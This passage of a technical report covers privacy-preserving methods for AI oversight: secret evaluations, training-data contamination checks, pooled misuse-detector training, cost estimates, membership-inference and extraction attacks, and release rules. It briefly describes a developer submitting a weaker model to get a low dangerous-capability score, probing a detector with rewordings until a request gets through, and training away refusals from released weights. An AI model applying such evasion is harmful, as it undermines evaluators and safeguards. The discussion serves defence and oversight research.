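Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities often want a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what it could do if someone removed them. The developer does not sell this version, so the evaluator cannot check it directly against the public service. A developer that wanted a low score could submit a weaker model, and a cryptographic commitment would not expose this. To detect it, the evaluator could add questions on harmless subjects such as school chemistry. If the submitted model does much worse on these than the public one, it is probably not the same model with its safeguards removed.

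Developers need some assurance about the test too. In the audit scheme of Rajore and colleagues, the benchmark's owner also proves in zero knowledge that the evaluation used the questions the owner had committed to. If several developers take the test, the same commitment shows them that they were all tested on the same questions.

### Looking for test questions in the training data

The questions in a secret test may already be in the model's training data. The evaluator can't ask the developer to search for them without revealing them. Private set intersection, a kind of MPC, finds the items two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

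The two sides first convert their texts to lower case, remove punctuation and split the words into overlapping runs of, say, 13. They turn each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same text. Exchanging these numbers directly would be unsafe because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Each side therefore disguises its numbers by raising them to a secret power. In this small example, the arithmetic is modulo 23, the evaluator's secret power is 5 and the developer's is 3.

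| | Test question | Same text in training data | Different text in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| After its owner's power | 2⁵ → 9 | 2³ → 8 | 3³ → 4 |
| After the other side's power | 9³ → 16 | 8⁵ → 16 | 4⁵ → 12 |

The matching texts both end up as 16, because raising a number to the power of 5 and then 3 gives the same result as doing it in the other order. The developer shuffles the test questions' numbers before returning them, so the evaluator can count the matches but cannot tell which questions matched. Real systems use numbers large enough that nobody can work out the secret powers.

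Training sets are so large that this is a big job. A trillion words contain nearly a trillion overlapping runs, so at 32 bytes each the disguised numbers would take up about 32 terabytes. The developer could also leave out documents it expects to match, so it should commit to its training data before training. The evaluator can also cheat by submitting passages from a copyrighted book to find out whether the developer trained on it. If the evaluator had to commit to its test questions beforehand, an auditor could check for this.

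Exact matching misses paraphrases, because changing one word gives a completely different hash. If someone changes every tenth word of a question, no run of 13 words stays the same. Shorter runs would catch more paraphrases but would also match many common phrases. Exact matching also misses translations, even though, as Rajore and colleagues point out, a model trained on the English original of a test may do better on the translated version.

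Keyword searches can miss many relevant documents, as a project by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined showed. An outside evaluator wrote a keyword search for documents about three biological agents, and EleutherAI approved the code and ran it on more than 200,000 private training documents. The search found 79% of the known documents about one bacterium but only 57% of those about influenza. EleutherAI could also see what the evaluator was looking for, which would be unacceptable for secret test questions.

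To find paraphrases, the parties could turn each passage into a vector that represents its meaning and look for similar vectors on shares. Comparing 1,000 questions with a billion passages takes a trillion comparisons. At the 432 bytes per comparison in Xie and colleagues' training system, each party would send 432 terabytes, not counting the work of calculating the similarities. The parties could reduce the number of comparisons by first sorting passages into broad topics, though they would miss some matches.

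*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) instead uses language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside an enclave to compare private texts by meaning. One of its experiments used 250 Wikipedia abstracts. Having a model read every passage in a training set would be far too slow, but it could check a short list of likely matches from a faster search.

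## Estimating the cost, from a small adapter to a frontier model

Developers can estimate the resources a job will need before they build anything, because the computing parties exchange the same pattern of messages whatever the secret data are. By such estimates, it is feasible for a pool to train a misuse detector on secret shares, but pretraining a frontier model that way is far from feasible.

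### From bytes and rounds to hours

A job on shares takes roughly

time = bytes each party sends ÷ bandwidth + rounds × delay + computing time.

For a language model, it is easiest to count bytes per token and rounds per training step. Traffic grows with the number of tokens, but the number of rounds per step hardly depends on batch size.

In *VeilTune*, for instance, each block applies GELU to 4,096 values per token. The published traffic works out to nearly a kilobyte per value, or about 4 megabytes per token in each block. Seven blocks do this for every token, so GELU accounts for 28 of the 48 megabytes of traffic per token. Instead of adding up every operation by hand, programmers can run one step on invented records and read the totals from the program's counters.

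Xie and colleagues timed the same step on two networks, so their results can be used to test the formula. The step took 664 seconds on the slower network, which had a bandwidth of 200 megabits per second and a delay of 40 milliseconds. The 25.9 gigabytes of traffic per party presumably includes data received as well as sent, because sending that much would have taken 1,036 seconds. If half of it went each way, sending took 518 seconds. The step's 1,208 rounds, not counting the optimiser, add 48 seconds at 40 milliseconds each. On the fast local network, the step took 60 seconds, of which sending and waiting account for only about 36, leaving 24 for computing. Adding these three times gives an estimate of 590 seconds for the slow network, which is 11% too low but accurate enough to decide whether a job is worth starting.

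The offline phase adds 6.8 gigabytes per step in this case. Running it in advance helps only if the parties can store the material and don't use it up faster than the dealer can replace it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a small image classifier run with function secret sharing over a slow long-distance link. The parties could classify about six images per second while they had stored keys, and 0.4 per second once the keys ran out. Storage speed can also be a bottleneck. With BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, reading the keys from a disk at 1 gigabyte per second cut the online rate to 12% of the rate with keys in memory.

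### Two kinds of MPC and homomorphic encryption

Published timings are hard to compare because each system ran on different machines. Huang and colleagues compared three methods on the same hardware, with one A6000 graphics processor per party. The first was MPC that splits shares into bits for every comparison, in an optimised version of CrypTen. The second was SIGMA, which uses function secret sharing, and the third was NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption on a single server that knows the model's weights. The MPC network times are calculated from counts of rounds and bytes, much as above.

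The table shows how many seconds BERT-Base took to process one input of 128 tokens. The first two networks carry 1 gigabyte per second and differ only in delay, which is 0.02 milliseconds on the local network and 70 milliseconds on the wide-area one. The slow wide-area network has the same delay as the wide-area one but carries only 70 megabytes per second.

| Method | Local | Wide-area | Slow wide-area |
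|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with bitwise comparisons, online | 8.2 | 186 | 232 |
| The same, with the offline phase | 9.1 | 187 | 243 |
| MPC with function secret sharing, online | 2.3 | 34 | 47 |
| The same, with the offline phase | 24 | 55 | 301 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The ranking of the three methods depends on the network and on whether the offline phase is included. Function secret sharing has the fastest online phase on every network, but it is the slowest method on the slow network once the keys are included. The figure for homomorphic encryption is partly an estimate, because the largest layer did not fit in the graphics processor's memory.

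For a single input, more bandwidth hardly speeds up MPC with bitwise comparisons. On a wide-area network with fifty times the bandwidth, the online time fell only from 186 to 182 seconds, because the parties spend nearly all of it waiting for messages to arrive. At 70 milliseconds per round, the difference between this time and the local-network time implies about 2,500 rounds.

Batching helps a great deal because all the inputs in a batch share the same communication rounds. Processing 128 inputs at a time instead of one raised throughput by a factor of 51 on the fastest wide-area network. With function secret sharing, the gain was a factor of 25, or only 6.4 including the offline phase, because every input needs its own keys. Training and multiple-choice tests suit large batches, but long written answers don't, because each token can't be computed until the previous one is finished.

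### The bill for moving data

Huang and colleagues found that most of the price of MPC comes from what cloud firms charge for data leaving their network. They assume Amazon's prices of about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics processor and $0.02 per gigabyte transferred.

Their timings imply that MPC with bitwise comparisons moves about 3 gigabytes for each BERT-Base input, which costs $0.06 to transfer. The two machines add about $0.014 per input when inputs are run in batches of 128 on the ordinary wide-area network. With function secret sharing, the keys alone are about 17 gigabytes, which cost $0.35 to transfer, and the machines add about $0.05. Homomorphic encryption moves almost no data but occupies a machine for 149 seconds, which costs $0.15. Function secret sharing therefore gives the fastest answers but is also the most expensive method, and preparing its keys overnight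 saves time without reducing the cost.

### Why the parties are usually far apart

Huang and colleagues treat the wide-area network as the normal case and the local network as an optimistic reference point, because non-collusion is difficult to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or one provider controls them. Many papers nevertheless lead with the local-network figures, which look much better.

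Two organisations could put their machines in the same building and join them with a short cable, but that would bring back the risks of shared hosting. Separate sites avoid those risks but add network delay to every round of communication, even within one country. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle.

### The misuse detector

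The three developers in the running example have 60,000 conversations of 128 tokens each, or 7.7 million tokens in total. If they trained an adapter on RoBERTa-large in one pass over this data, each party would handle about 370 terabytes, at *VeilTune*'s rate of 48 megabytes per token. The run would take ten days on the local network, at 0.11 seconds per token, or 109 days on the 200-megabit network.

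The formula shows that bandwidth is worth buying. With 1 gigabyte per second and the same 40-millisecond delay, the parties would need about a week: two days sending, one day waiting and four days computing. Transfer charges would be around $7,300, plus perhaps $2,000 for the offline phase, which is negligible for a company that trains frontier models.

Truncation failures would waste some of that week. At the failure rate of the published runs, batches of 32 such conversations would lose more than half their steps. Batches of eight would lose about a fifth, but they would require four times as many steps, which would increase the waiting time from one day to four.

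### Ten trillion tokens

By the same arithmetic, pretraining is far beyond this scale. *VeilTune*'s run on SST-2, the film-review task, used about 82,000 tokens, in 150 steps of 32 sentences with about 17 tokens each.

| | SST-2 run | Per token | Ten trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per party | 3.9 terabytes | 48 megabytes | 480 exabytes |
| Time, local network | 2.5 hours | 0.11 seconds | 35,000 years |
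| Time, 200 megabits per second | 27.7 hours | 1.2 seconds | 390,000 years |
| Transfer charge at $0.02 per gigabyte | $78 | $0.001 | $9.6 billion |

An exabyte is a million terabytes. If the traffic figures count both directions, the two parties would owe $9.6 billion together, since only the sender pays. The offline phase would add about a quarter to that.

Even a small model can be trained on ten trillion tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion weights trained on about 10.5 trillion. Near the frontier, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for its larger model, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At *VeilTune*'s rate, 33 trillion tokens would take 1,600 exabytes, 115,000 years and $32 billion.

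The extrapolation assumes that traffic per token stays constant, which holds fairly well over the range Xie and colleagues tested. Excluding the optimiser, traffic was between 38 and 51 megabytes per token on all four of their tasks, with texts averaging 17 to 100 tokens. Nearly all the other assumptions make the estimate too low. *VeilTune* trains a small adapter rather than pretraining a model, and it runs only eight blocks on shares.

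A model with 32 blocks, each four times as wide as RoBERTa-large's, has roughly 6 billion weights. If nobody may see the weights, all 32 blocks have to run on shares. That is four times as many blocks, with four times as many values in each, so the traffic per token is about 16 times as high. Ten trillion tokens would generate 7,700 exabytes of traffic, which would cost about $150 billion to transfer. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would raise those figures to 25,000 exabytes and $500 billion, even though this model uses far fewer weights per token than DeepSeek's.

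Computing time would grow faster than traffic. Making each layer four times as wide gives it 16 times as many weights, and keeping the weights secret adds more work. According to Tang and colleagues, each party does about three times the ordinary number of multiplications when both the weights and the inputs are secret and the parties use Beaver triples.

Training every weight also increases the optimiser's communication. *VeilTune*'s update takes 3.3 gigabytes per step, or about 25 kilobytes for each adapter weight. At that rate, updating 8.6 billion weights would take over 200 terabytes per step. The Japanese model took 3.5 million steps, so the updates alone would come to about 760 exabytes. A simpler optimiser than Adam would avoid most of this.

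Longer texts also raise the estimate, because attention compares each token with many others. On the Yelp reviews, which average 100 tokens, softmax accounted for 9.5 megabytes per token. That figure grows in proportion to text length, so at 4,000 tokens it would be about 380 megabytes per token, or half that in a model where each token attends only to earlier ones.

### How far progress could close the gap

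The parties could shorten the 35,000 years by dividing a large batch among many pairs of servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, sees economic reasons to keep a training run to about nine months or less. To finish in that time, the parties would have to compute some 46,000 times as fast as Xie and colleagues' two servers.

The bandwidth for this exists. Even moving 480 exabytes in nine months would require about 10 terabytes per second each way, which 200 of the fastest private links in Huang and colleagues' study could carry. At Amazon's port price of $0.0236 per second, 200 ports would cost about $110 million for the nine months, compared with $9.6 billion in transfer charges. The dollar figure is therefore the least certain number in the extrapolation, since companies that leased their own fibre might pay much less.

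Network delay is harder to reduce by spending more, because each training step needs the weights from the step before and extra machines cannot run the steps in parallel. With *VeilTune*'s 1,208 rounds per step and a delay of 40 milliseconds per round, 3.5 million steps would spend more than five years waiting for messages. A model with 32 blocks on shares would need about four times as many rounds. Larger batches reduce the number of steps. In the last phase of the Japanese model's training, each step covered 8.4 million tokens. At that size the whole run would take 1.25 million steps, and the wait would be just under two years for eight blocks or between seven and eight years for 32. Signals in optical fibre already travel at two thirds of the speed of light, so most of the delay between distant cities will remain.

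Graphics processors have made MPC much faster. Tang and colleagues write that CryptGPU was up to eight times as fast as frameworks that used ordinary processors, and that Piranha was four times as fast as CryptGPU. But *VeilTune* already runs on graphics processors, so the extrapolation includes much of that gain, and faster chips would not reduce the network traffic.

Better protocols would help, but recent gains have been modest. Ma and colleagues' protocol runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, which is two years older, with 9% to 16% less online traffic and keys 20% to 24% smaller. Tang and colleagues replaced each large weight matrix with two thin ones, which made inference up to 33% faster and the offline phase up to 88% shorter. Xie and colleagues made a larger gain in training, cutting traffic by a factor of 2.4 compared with a step built from standard parts.

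Cutting the cost from $500 billion to $50 million would require a 10,000-fold reduction. If traffic halved every two years, which is much faster than the improvement on SIGMA, that would take about 27 years.

A new kind of protocol could improve efficiency faster than the trend suggests. Computing one GELU value now takes nearly a kilobyte of traffic, about 60 times the 16 bytes needed to open a single masked number, counting both directions. Function secret sharing already comes close to the lower figure in its online phase, but it needs large keys. In Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-Neo, the keys took up 17 times as much data as the online messages. A way to generate the keys from short seeds, without a dealer sending them, would change the estimate more than any of the improvements above.

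Homomorphic encryption stands to gain more from faster chips. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B processed a prompt in 21.6 seconds on eight graphics processors, and that BERT-Base on one processor ran 24.5 times as fast as the published time for an earlier system, THOR. Huang and colleagues, whose test predates *TurboFHE*, projected the effect of computing becoming 100 times faster relative to networks. Homomorphic encryption still struggled to match the online speed of function secret sharing, but with the offline phase included, function secret sharing soon became the slowest of the three methods. All these figures are for running a finished model, and pretraining would take far more work. Enclaves add much less overhead, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found that this overhead shrinks as inputs and batches grow.

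### Jobs by order of magnitude

The table lists the jobs from this and earlier sections in order of traffic, with transfer charges calculated at $0.02 per gigabyte. The systems ran on different machines and their traffic was measured in different ways, so differences of less than tenfold mean little.

| Job | Traffic | Transfer charge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up 600 incident counts from each of three developers | Kilobytes | Nothing | Under a second |
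| Add up updates to 10 million weights, 100 rounds | 4 GB per owner | $0.08 | Minutes, plus ordinary training |
| Train a final layer on 20,895 photographs | 64 GB | $1 | 3.4 hours |
| Train an adapter on 32 short sentences, 150 steps | 3.9 TB | $78 | 2.5 hours |
| Fine-tune all of RoBERTa-large on the same task | 67 TB | $1,300 | 66 hours |
| Train an adapter on 60,000 conversations, one pass (estimate) | 370 TB | $7,300 | A week or two on a fast link |
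| Test a 7-billion-weight model on 5,153 passages | 199 TB, plus about 1,300 TB of keys | $30,000 | 18 hours, plus five days to deliver keys |
| Train an adapter on ten trillion tokens (estimate) | 480 million TB | $9.6 billion | 35,000 years on two servers |
| Pretrain a 6-billion-weight model on 33 trillion tokens (estimate) | 25 billion TB | $500 billion | Over a million years on two servers |

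## Releasing a model or a score without giving away the data

Every computation on secret shares ends when the computing parties open a result. The definition of security covers only what leaks beyond that result, so even a perfect protocol doesn't protect a record that the result reveals.

### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose five developers use MPC to add up their incidents and get 120. Four of them then repeat the calculation without the fifth and get 97. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that the fifth developer had 23 incidents, even though neither run revealed anything except its total. With only two contributors, each can subtract its own count from a single total to get the other's.

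The Boston pay study required at least five employers for each result. That rule would have blocked the total of 97, but it would allow one total for six contributors and another for five of them, and subtracting the second from the first exposes the sixth contributor's figure in the same way. A pool is safer if it fixes the contributors for each period, publishes each total once, and checks every new request against the totals it has already released.

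Test scores allow similar subtraction. Suppose a developer knows a test's four true-or-false questions but not the answer key. It submits three versions of its model, each answering "true" to three questions and leaving one blank.

| Version | Questions answered "true" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |

Versions 1 and 2 differ only on questions 2 and 3, so the extra point means that "true" is right for question 3 and wrong for question 2. Version 3 must have earned its other point on question 1. Version 1 also earned its only point there, so "true" is wrong for question 4. Three scores are therefore enough to work out four answers, and this pattern works for any answer key.

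Hiding the questions makes this harder but not impossible. A developer could submit a copy of its model altered to answer wrongly whenever a question mentions influenza. If the score falls from 140 to 128, the test has at least 12 questions that mention influenza.

Limiting the number of scores caps how much they can leak. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information, and a pass or fail result carries at most one. The key to 200 true-or-false questions can contain 200 bits. A developer limited to scoring three versions would get at most 23 bits, which could reveal a few facts about the test but not the whole key.

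### Finding out who was in the training data

A trained model can also reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has the record usually tests this by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If this worked on the misuse detector, the attacker would learn that one of the developers had kept that conversation in its misuse records, which could harm a user who did nothing wrong.

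Researchers usually measure these attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker with huge resources could tell whether a text was in a pretrained model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on random halves of collections of web text, so they could compare models' outputs on texts that were and weren't in their training data. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a suitable amount of data, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. The attack grew stronger when training repeated the data, and for a model with 140 million weights, the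 AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

Fine-tuning is riskier because it uses less data and often repeats it, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. *VeilTune*'s film-review run is an extreme case, since it went over the same 32 examples 150 times. A single pass over the pool's 60,000 conversations should expose each one much less.

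*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests the closest equivalent to the pooled detector. The researchers fine-tuned language models with 1 to 12 billion weights to flag harmful requests, jailbreaks and distressed users, using public datasets in place of real customers' records. The attacker sees the target classifier's probabilities and concentrates on conversations that a separately trained classifier scores as borderline. If the target classifier labels one of these with high confidence, it has probably memorised that conversation.

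For a classifier that detects users in distress, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations it targeted, 3.5 times as many as standard attacks found, while wrongly picking 5% of those from outside the training data. If half of the attacker's candidates were really in the training data, about 79% of the attacker's picks would be correct, but if only one in 100 was, about 4% would be. The attack is therefore much more useful to someone with a short list of suspected conversations than to someone searching millions.

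A model can leak information about sensitive text that was never in its input. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a teacher model is given a confidential reference answer and guides a student model that is given only the question. Across 15 student models trained on mathematics, medicine or programming, the paper's attack had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each model. The attacker needed the candidate record, the teacher model, the training settings and similar data to train comparison models.

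This result also shows the limits of testing a detector before release. The developers could hold back some records, run an attack on shares and open only its AUC. But on one of the mathematics models, the simplest attack had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than guessing. A low AUC from a weak attack is therefore little evidence that a detector is safe to release.

### Extracting memorised text

Extraction is more serious, because the attacker obtains text it did not already have. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on 14 books. The attack often reproduced at least part of the first chapter almost exactly before the output diverged from the book. Starting at later chapters revealed more memorised text, so the main results understate what the models had memorised. Generating the text with Gemini 2.5 Pro typically cost less than a dollar.

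Models with public weights can memorise just as heavily. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Meta's Llama models from version 3 onwards had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimate.

These books are a poor guide to the risk for private conversations, because popular books and quotations from them appear many times on the web, while most conversations appear once in a training set. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were in it, and none of those was practical to extract. Extracting even the most exposed one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Removing duplicates before training, including copies of the same prompt from different developers,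 is therefore a useful defence.

A detector that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" cannot output the text of a conversation, but a recipient with the weights can use the model in other ways. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, so an attacker could blank out a name in a conversation and see what the fine-tuned model predicts. This attack should be weak because the adapter was trained only to predict the two labels, but the developers should test it.

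### Releasing weights or answering queries

Anyone who receives the weights can run unlimited attacks in private, and the pool cannot take the weights back. Alternatively, the computing parties can keep the detector secret-shared and answer queries themselves, which lets them count each user's queries, return only a label, and stop answering if something looks wrong.

Query limits are better at preventing bulk attacks than targeted ones. Testing whether one conversation was in the training data may take only a few queries. Copying the detector may also take few, since Xie and colleagues closely copied an adapter from the scores for a single batch. Returning labels without scores gives an attacker less information, but *Leaky Students* reports that some membership leakage remains even when the attacker sees only generated text.

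Running live moderation on shares would also be expensive. At the earlier estimate of $0.06 in transfer charges for one BERT-Base input, checking a million conversations would cost $60,000 every day, and RoBERTa-large would cost more. To screen all their traffic, the three developers would probably have to release the weights to one another. They could keep a second, more sensitive detector on shares for the few cases their investigators find difficult.

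Xie and colleagues protect the adapter throughout training, but explicitly exclude attacks on the finished adapter from their security goal. Any system that reveals an exact model at the end also leaves it unprotected against such attacks. To limit what others can learn from the model itself, the parties have to change how they train it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output, usually by adding random noise. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the randomised calculation, and S any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

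Pr[M(D₁) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D₂) is in S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The small number δ allows for rare cases in which the guarantee fails.

Suppose the true number of incidents is 120, and would be 119 without one particular incident. The parties add noise with an average size of 1, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The chance that they publish 121 or more is 18.4% with the incident and 6.8% without it. The first chance is exp(1), or about 2.72, times the second, so ε is 1. Someone who sees the published figure gets only a weak hint about whether the incident was included.

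Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZero*, give a formula for the best possible membership attack when a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data. If δ is negligible, the attacker is right at most this often:

| ε | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Real attacks usually fall short of these limits. But at ε = 8 the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, so developers who choose that value are relying on experiments to show that their model is private.

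The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Noise with an average size of 1 hides a single incident but not a developer's whole count. The two totals in the first example might come out as 121.3 and 96.2, and the difference of 25.1 is still close to the fifth developer's 23. The pool could hide any developer's count at ε = 1 by capping each count at 50 and adding noise with an average size of 50, but that would make a total of 120 nearly useless. With so few contributors, it is better not to publish the second total.

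Privacy guarantees are also weaker for people with several conversations. If each conversation has a guarantee of ε = 2, a user with five has a weaker guarantee of ε = 10. *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reviews 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy. Only about a quarter protected whole users, and none of those trained on pooled, encrypted data. The misuse pool could limit each user to one or two conversations, but the limit would apply only within each company unless the parties used secret shares to match accounts across companies.

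### Adding noise during training

For a neural network, the usual method is to clip each record's gradient to a maximum size at every training step and add noise to the sum. Suppose a model has one weight, and three records give gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 6. The third is so large that it would stand out in the sum. With a limit of 1, the parties cut it to 1, and the sum becomes 1.1. They then add noise, say −0.6, which gives 0.5, and divide by three to get the noisy average gradient. A real model has many weights, so the parties clip the length of each record's whole gradient vector.

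The amount of noise depends on the limit, not the number of records. Noise of −0.6 lowers the average of three gradients by 0.2 but the average of 3,000 by only 0.0002. Private training therefore works best with very large batches.

Nobody who will see the result should know the noise, because they could subtract it. Capano and colleagues compare three ways to produce it:

- An outside party draws the noise and secret-shares it. This is efficient, but the outsider must not see the result.
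- Each computing party draws some noise and adds it to its own share. Because a party can later subtract its own part, the noise from the honest parties must be enough by itself. With two parties, each has to add the full amount, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large.
- The parties generate the noise on shares. They combine their random numbers, then use logarithms and sines to turn them into noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Nobody knows the noise, and there is no need to add extra in case of collusion.

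Generating noise on shares was several hundred times slower than drawing it locally, but it took only 2.9 seconds of a training step on shares that lasted more than 20 minutes.

The system in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, from Visa Research, generates all the noise before training starts, since the noise doesn't depend on the data. Two data owners hold different information about the same cases, as a bank and a credit card company might. Each runs its own frozen model on its part of the data and secret-shares the results among three servers, which train a final layer. At each step, the servers clip the secret-shared gradients, then add their shares of the noise, which they can do without exchanging messages. They reveal only the finished layer.

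Less noise is needed if nobody knows which records were in which batch. The servers can therefore secretly shuffle the shared records before each pass over the data. For large datasets, where shuffling is slow, the Visa researchers instead use noise correlated from one step to the next, so some of it cancels out.

### What privacy costs

Clipping is the slow part. Capano and colleagues trained a small image classifier on shares, with two servers on a local network. A step on 500 images took 6.5 seconds when the servers processed many images together, 628 seconds when they processed each image separately, as simple clipping requires, and 1,237 seconds once the clipping itself was included. Ordinary training has shortcuts that avoid most of this work, but Capano and colleagues found no equivalent for training on shares. If the pool's adapter training slowed by the same factor of 190, a one-week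 run would take more than three years. Training only a final layer would be much more manageable.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on who added the noise. These are the results for recognising handwritten digits:

| Training method | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| On shares, with noise generated jointly | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| Adding up owners' updates, with noise generated jointly | 87.1% | 90.0% |
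| Adding up owners' updates, where each of 100 owners adds noise and 99 may collude | 15.2% | 72.7% |

Ordinary training without noise reached 96.6% accuracy, so adding noise for privacy when training on shares lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On a harder task, classifying pictures of clothes, it lowered accuracy by two to three and a half points.

Language models lose more performance under differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model with a billion weights under differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table compares the model's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

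| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models perform similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data.

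The protection seemed to work. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some memorisation. But the guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so a secret that appears in many sequences has much weaker protection, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times.

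A pool that fine-tunes a public model needs to protect only its own records, but the noise added to protect them can still remove the benefit of training. In a medical test in *Leaky Students*, ordinary adapter training raised the score by 2.46 points, and the attacker's AUC was 0.787. With differential privacy, the AUC fell to 0.504, but the gain in score fell to 0.04 points. The developers should therefore check that a detector trained with differential privacy is still better than the one each company could train alone. They should compare them on secret shares, because opening a version without noise would undo the protection.

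Ertan and colleagues offer an alternative that loses much less accuracy. They draw 128 random subsets of a set of records, with each record in half of them, and secretly choose one subset as the training set. At each step, they test a random change to the weights and release only a single bit giving its direction. In the strictest version of their best method, this bit is the majority result across all 128 subsets, so it reveals nothing about which one they chose. On models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, accuracy stayed within two points of that of the same kind of training without privacy.

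The method hides which records were in the chosen half, but its guarantee assumes that the attacker already knows the full set. For the misuse detector, the sensitive fact is that a conversation was in the pool at all, so the method would not protect the users who most need protection.

Hughes and colleagues found that adding noise to a classifier's answers also weakened their attack, but filtering records by content did not. Adding noise suits a detector that remains secret-shared, because a recipient who had the weights could run the detector without the noise.

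### When the model itself is dangerous

Differential privacy protects individual records, but hazardous data can be dangerous because of what a model can learn from many records together. If 500 records describe the same laboratory technique, removing any one of them hardly changes what the model learns. Private training is meant to let a model learn general patterns, so the noise it adds could hide where each record came from and still leave a model that can explain the technique.

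The decision to release such a model should therefore depend on what it can do. A detector trained on requests for dangerous biology can label a request but can't answer it. An attacker could still use it to test rewordings of a request until one gets through. A detector trained to tell working instructions from faulty ones would be more dangerous, because someone could use it to pick out the best of a weaker model's attempts. The developers can reduce this risk by training on the requests without the answers.

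A general model fine-tuned on expert answers about the same subject could write instructions itself. Training it to refuse would offer little protection after release, because anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. The pool could instead run a hazardous-knowledge test on shares, on both the public base model and the fine-tuned one, before opening the weights. The parties would reveal only whether the fine-tuned model beat the base model by more than an agreed margin. That margin has to allow for chance, which can easily move a score by two or three percentage points on a test of about 300 questions.

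If the model fails this check, the parties can delete their shares or keep the model for vetted users. Keeping the model secret-shared prevents any one party from stealing the weights, but any of its answers could still be dangerous.

Scores can be sensitive too. A public ranking of how well models answer weapons questions without safeguards would help criminals choose which one to steal. Such scores should go only to the developer concerned and a regulator.

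### A release checklist

The members should agree on the terms of release before anyone submits data, and the program should open nothing else.

| Output | Who receives it | How often | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident totals | All contributors | Once per period, with no separate totals for subgroups | Any contributor, before submitting its count |
| Test score | The developer and the evaluator, or only a regulator if the subject is hazardous | For a fixed number of model versions | The evaluator, once the developer reaches the limit |
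| Detector weights | The contributing developers, under contract | Once per training run, after the privacy and hazard tests | Any data owner, before training starts |
| Detector answers | Named accounts, as labels without scores | Up to a daily limit for each account | Any computing party |
| General model trained on hazardous data | Nobody, unless it passes the hazard test | One decision per model | Any data owner or the regulator |

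How often the members release results matters for models as well as totals. If one developer leaves and the others retrain the detector without its data, comparing the two versions may show what that developer's records contributed. Differential privacy limits this leak, but its guarantee weakens with each release that uses the same records. Under the simplest accounting, a conversation used in five yearly detectors with ε = 2 each has a total ε of 10. The members should set a limit on total ε and stop using a record once it reaches that limit.

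The right to refuse a release needs technical enforcement. With additive shares, any computing party can block a release by withholding its share, so a data owner that is also a computing party has a veto. Other owners need a rule that the computing parties open a result only with every owner's signature. Owners should normally sign before the run, because refusing after seeing a test result reveals something about that result to the others. The hazard test should be the exception, and a failed result should block the release automatically.

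## Choosing between secret sharing, enclaves and other arrangements

The same release rules apply whichever method the developers use, because a detector trained in an enclave or by a trusted laboratory leaks as much about its training records as one trained on secret shares. The methods differ in whom the developers must trust while the job runs, what those people could see, how much slower the job becomes, and how large a job anyone has completed that way. This section covers enclaves first because the known confidential evaluations between developers and outside testers used them rather than secret sharing.

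### What an enclave does

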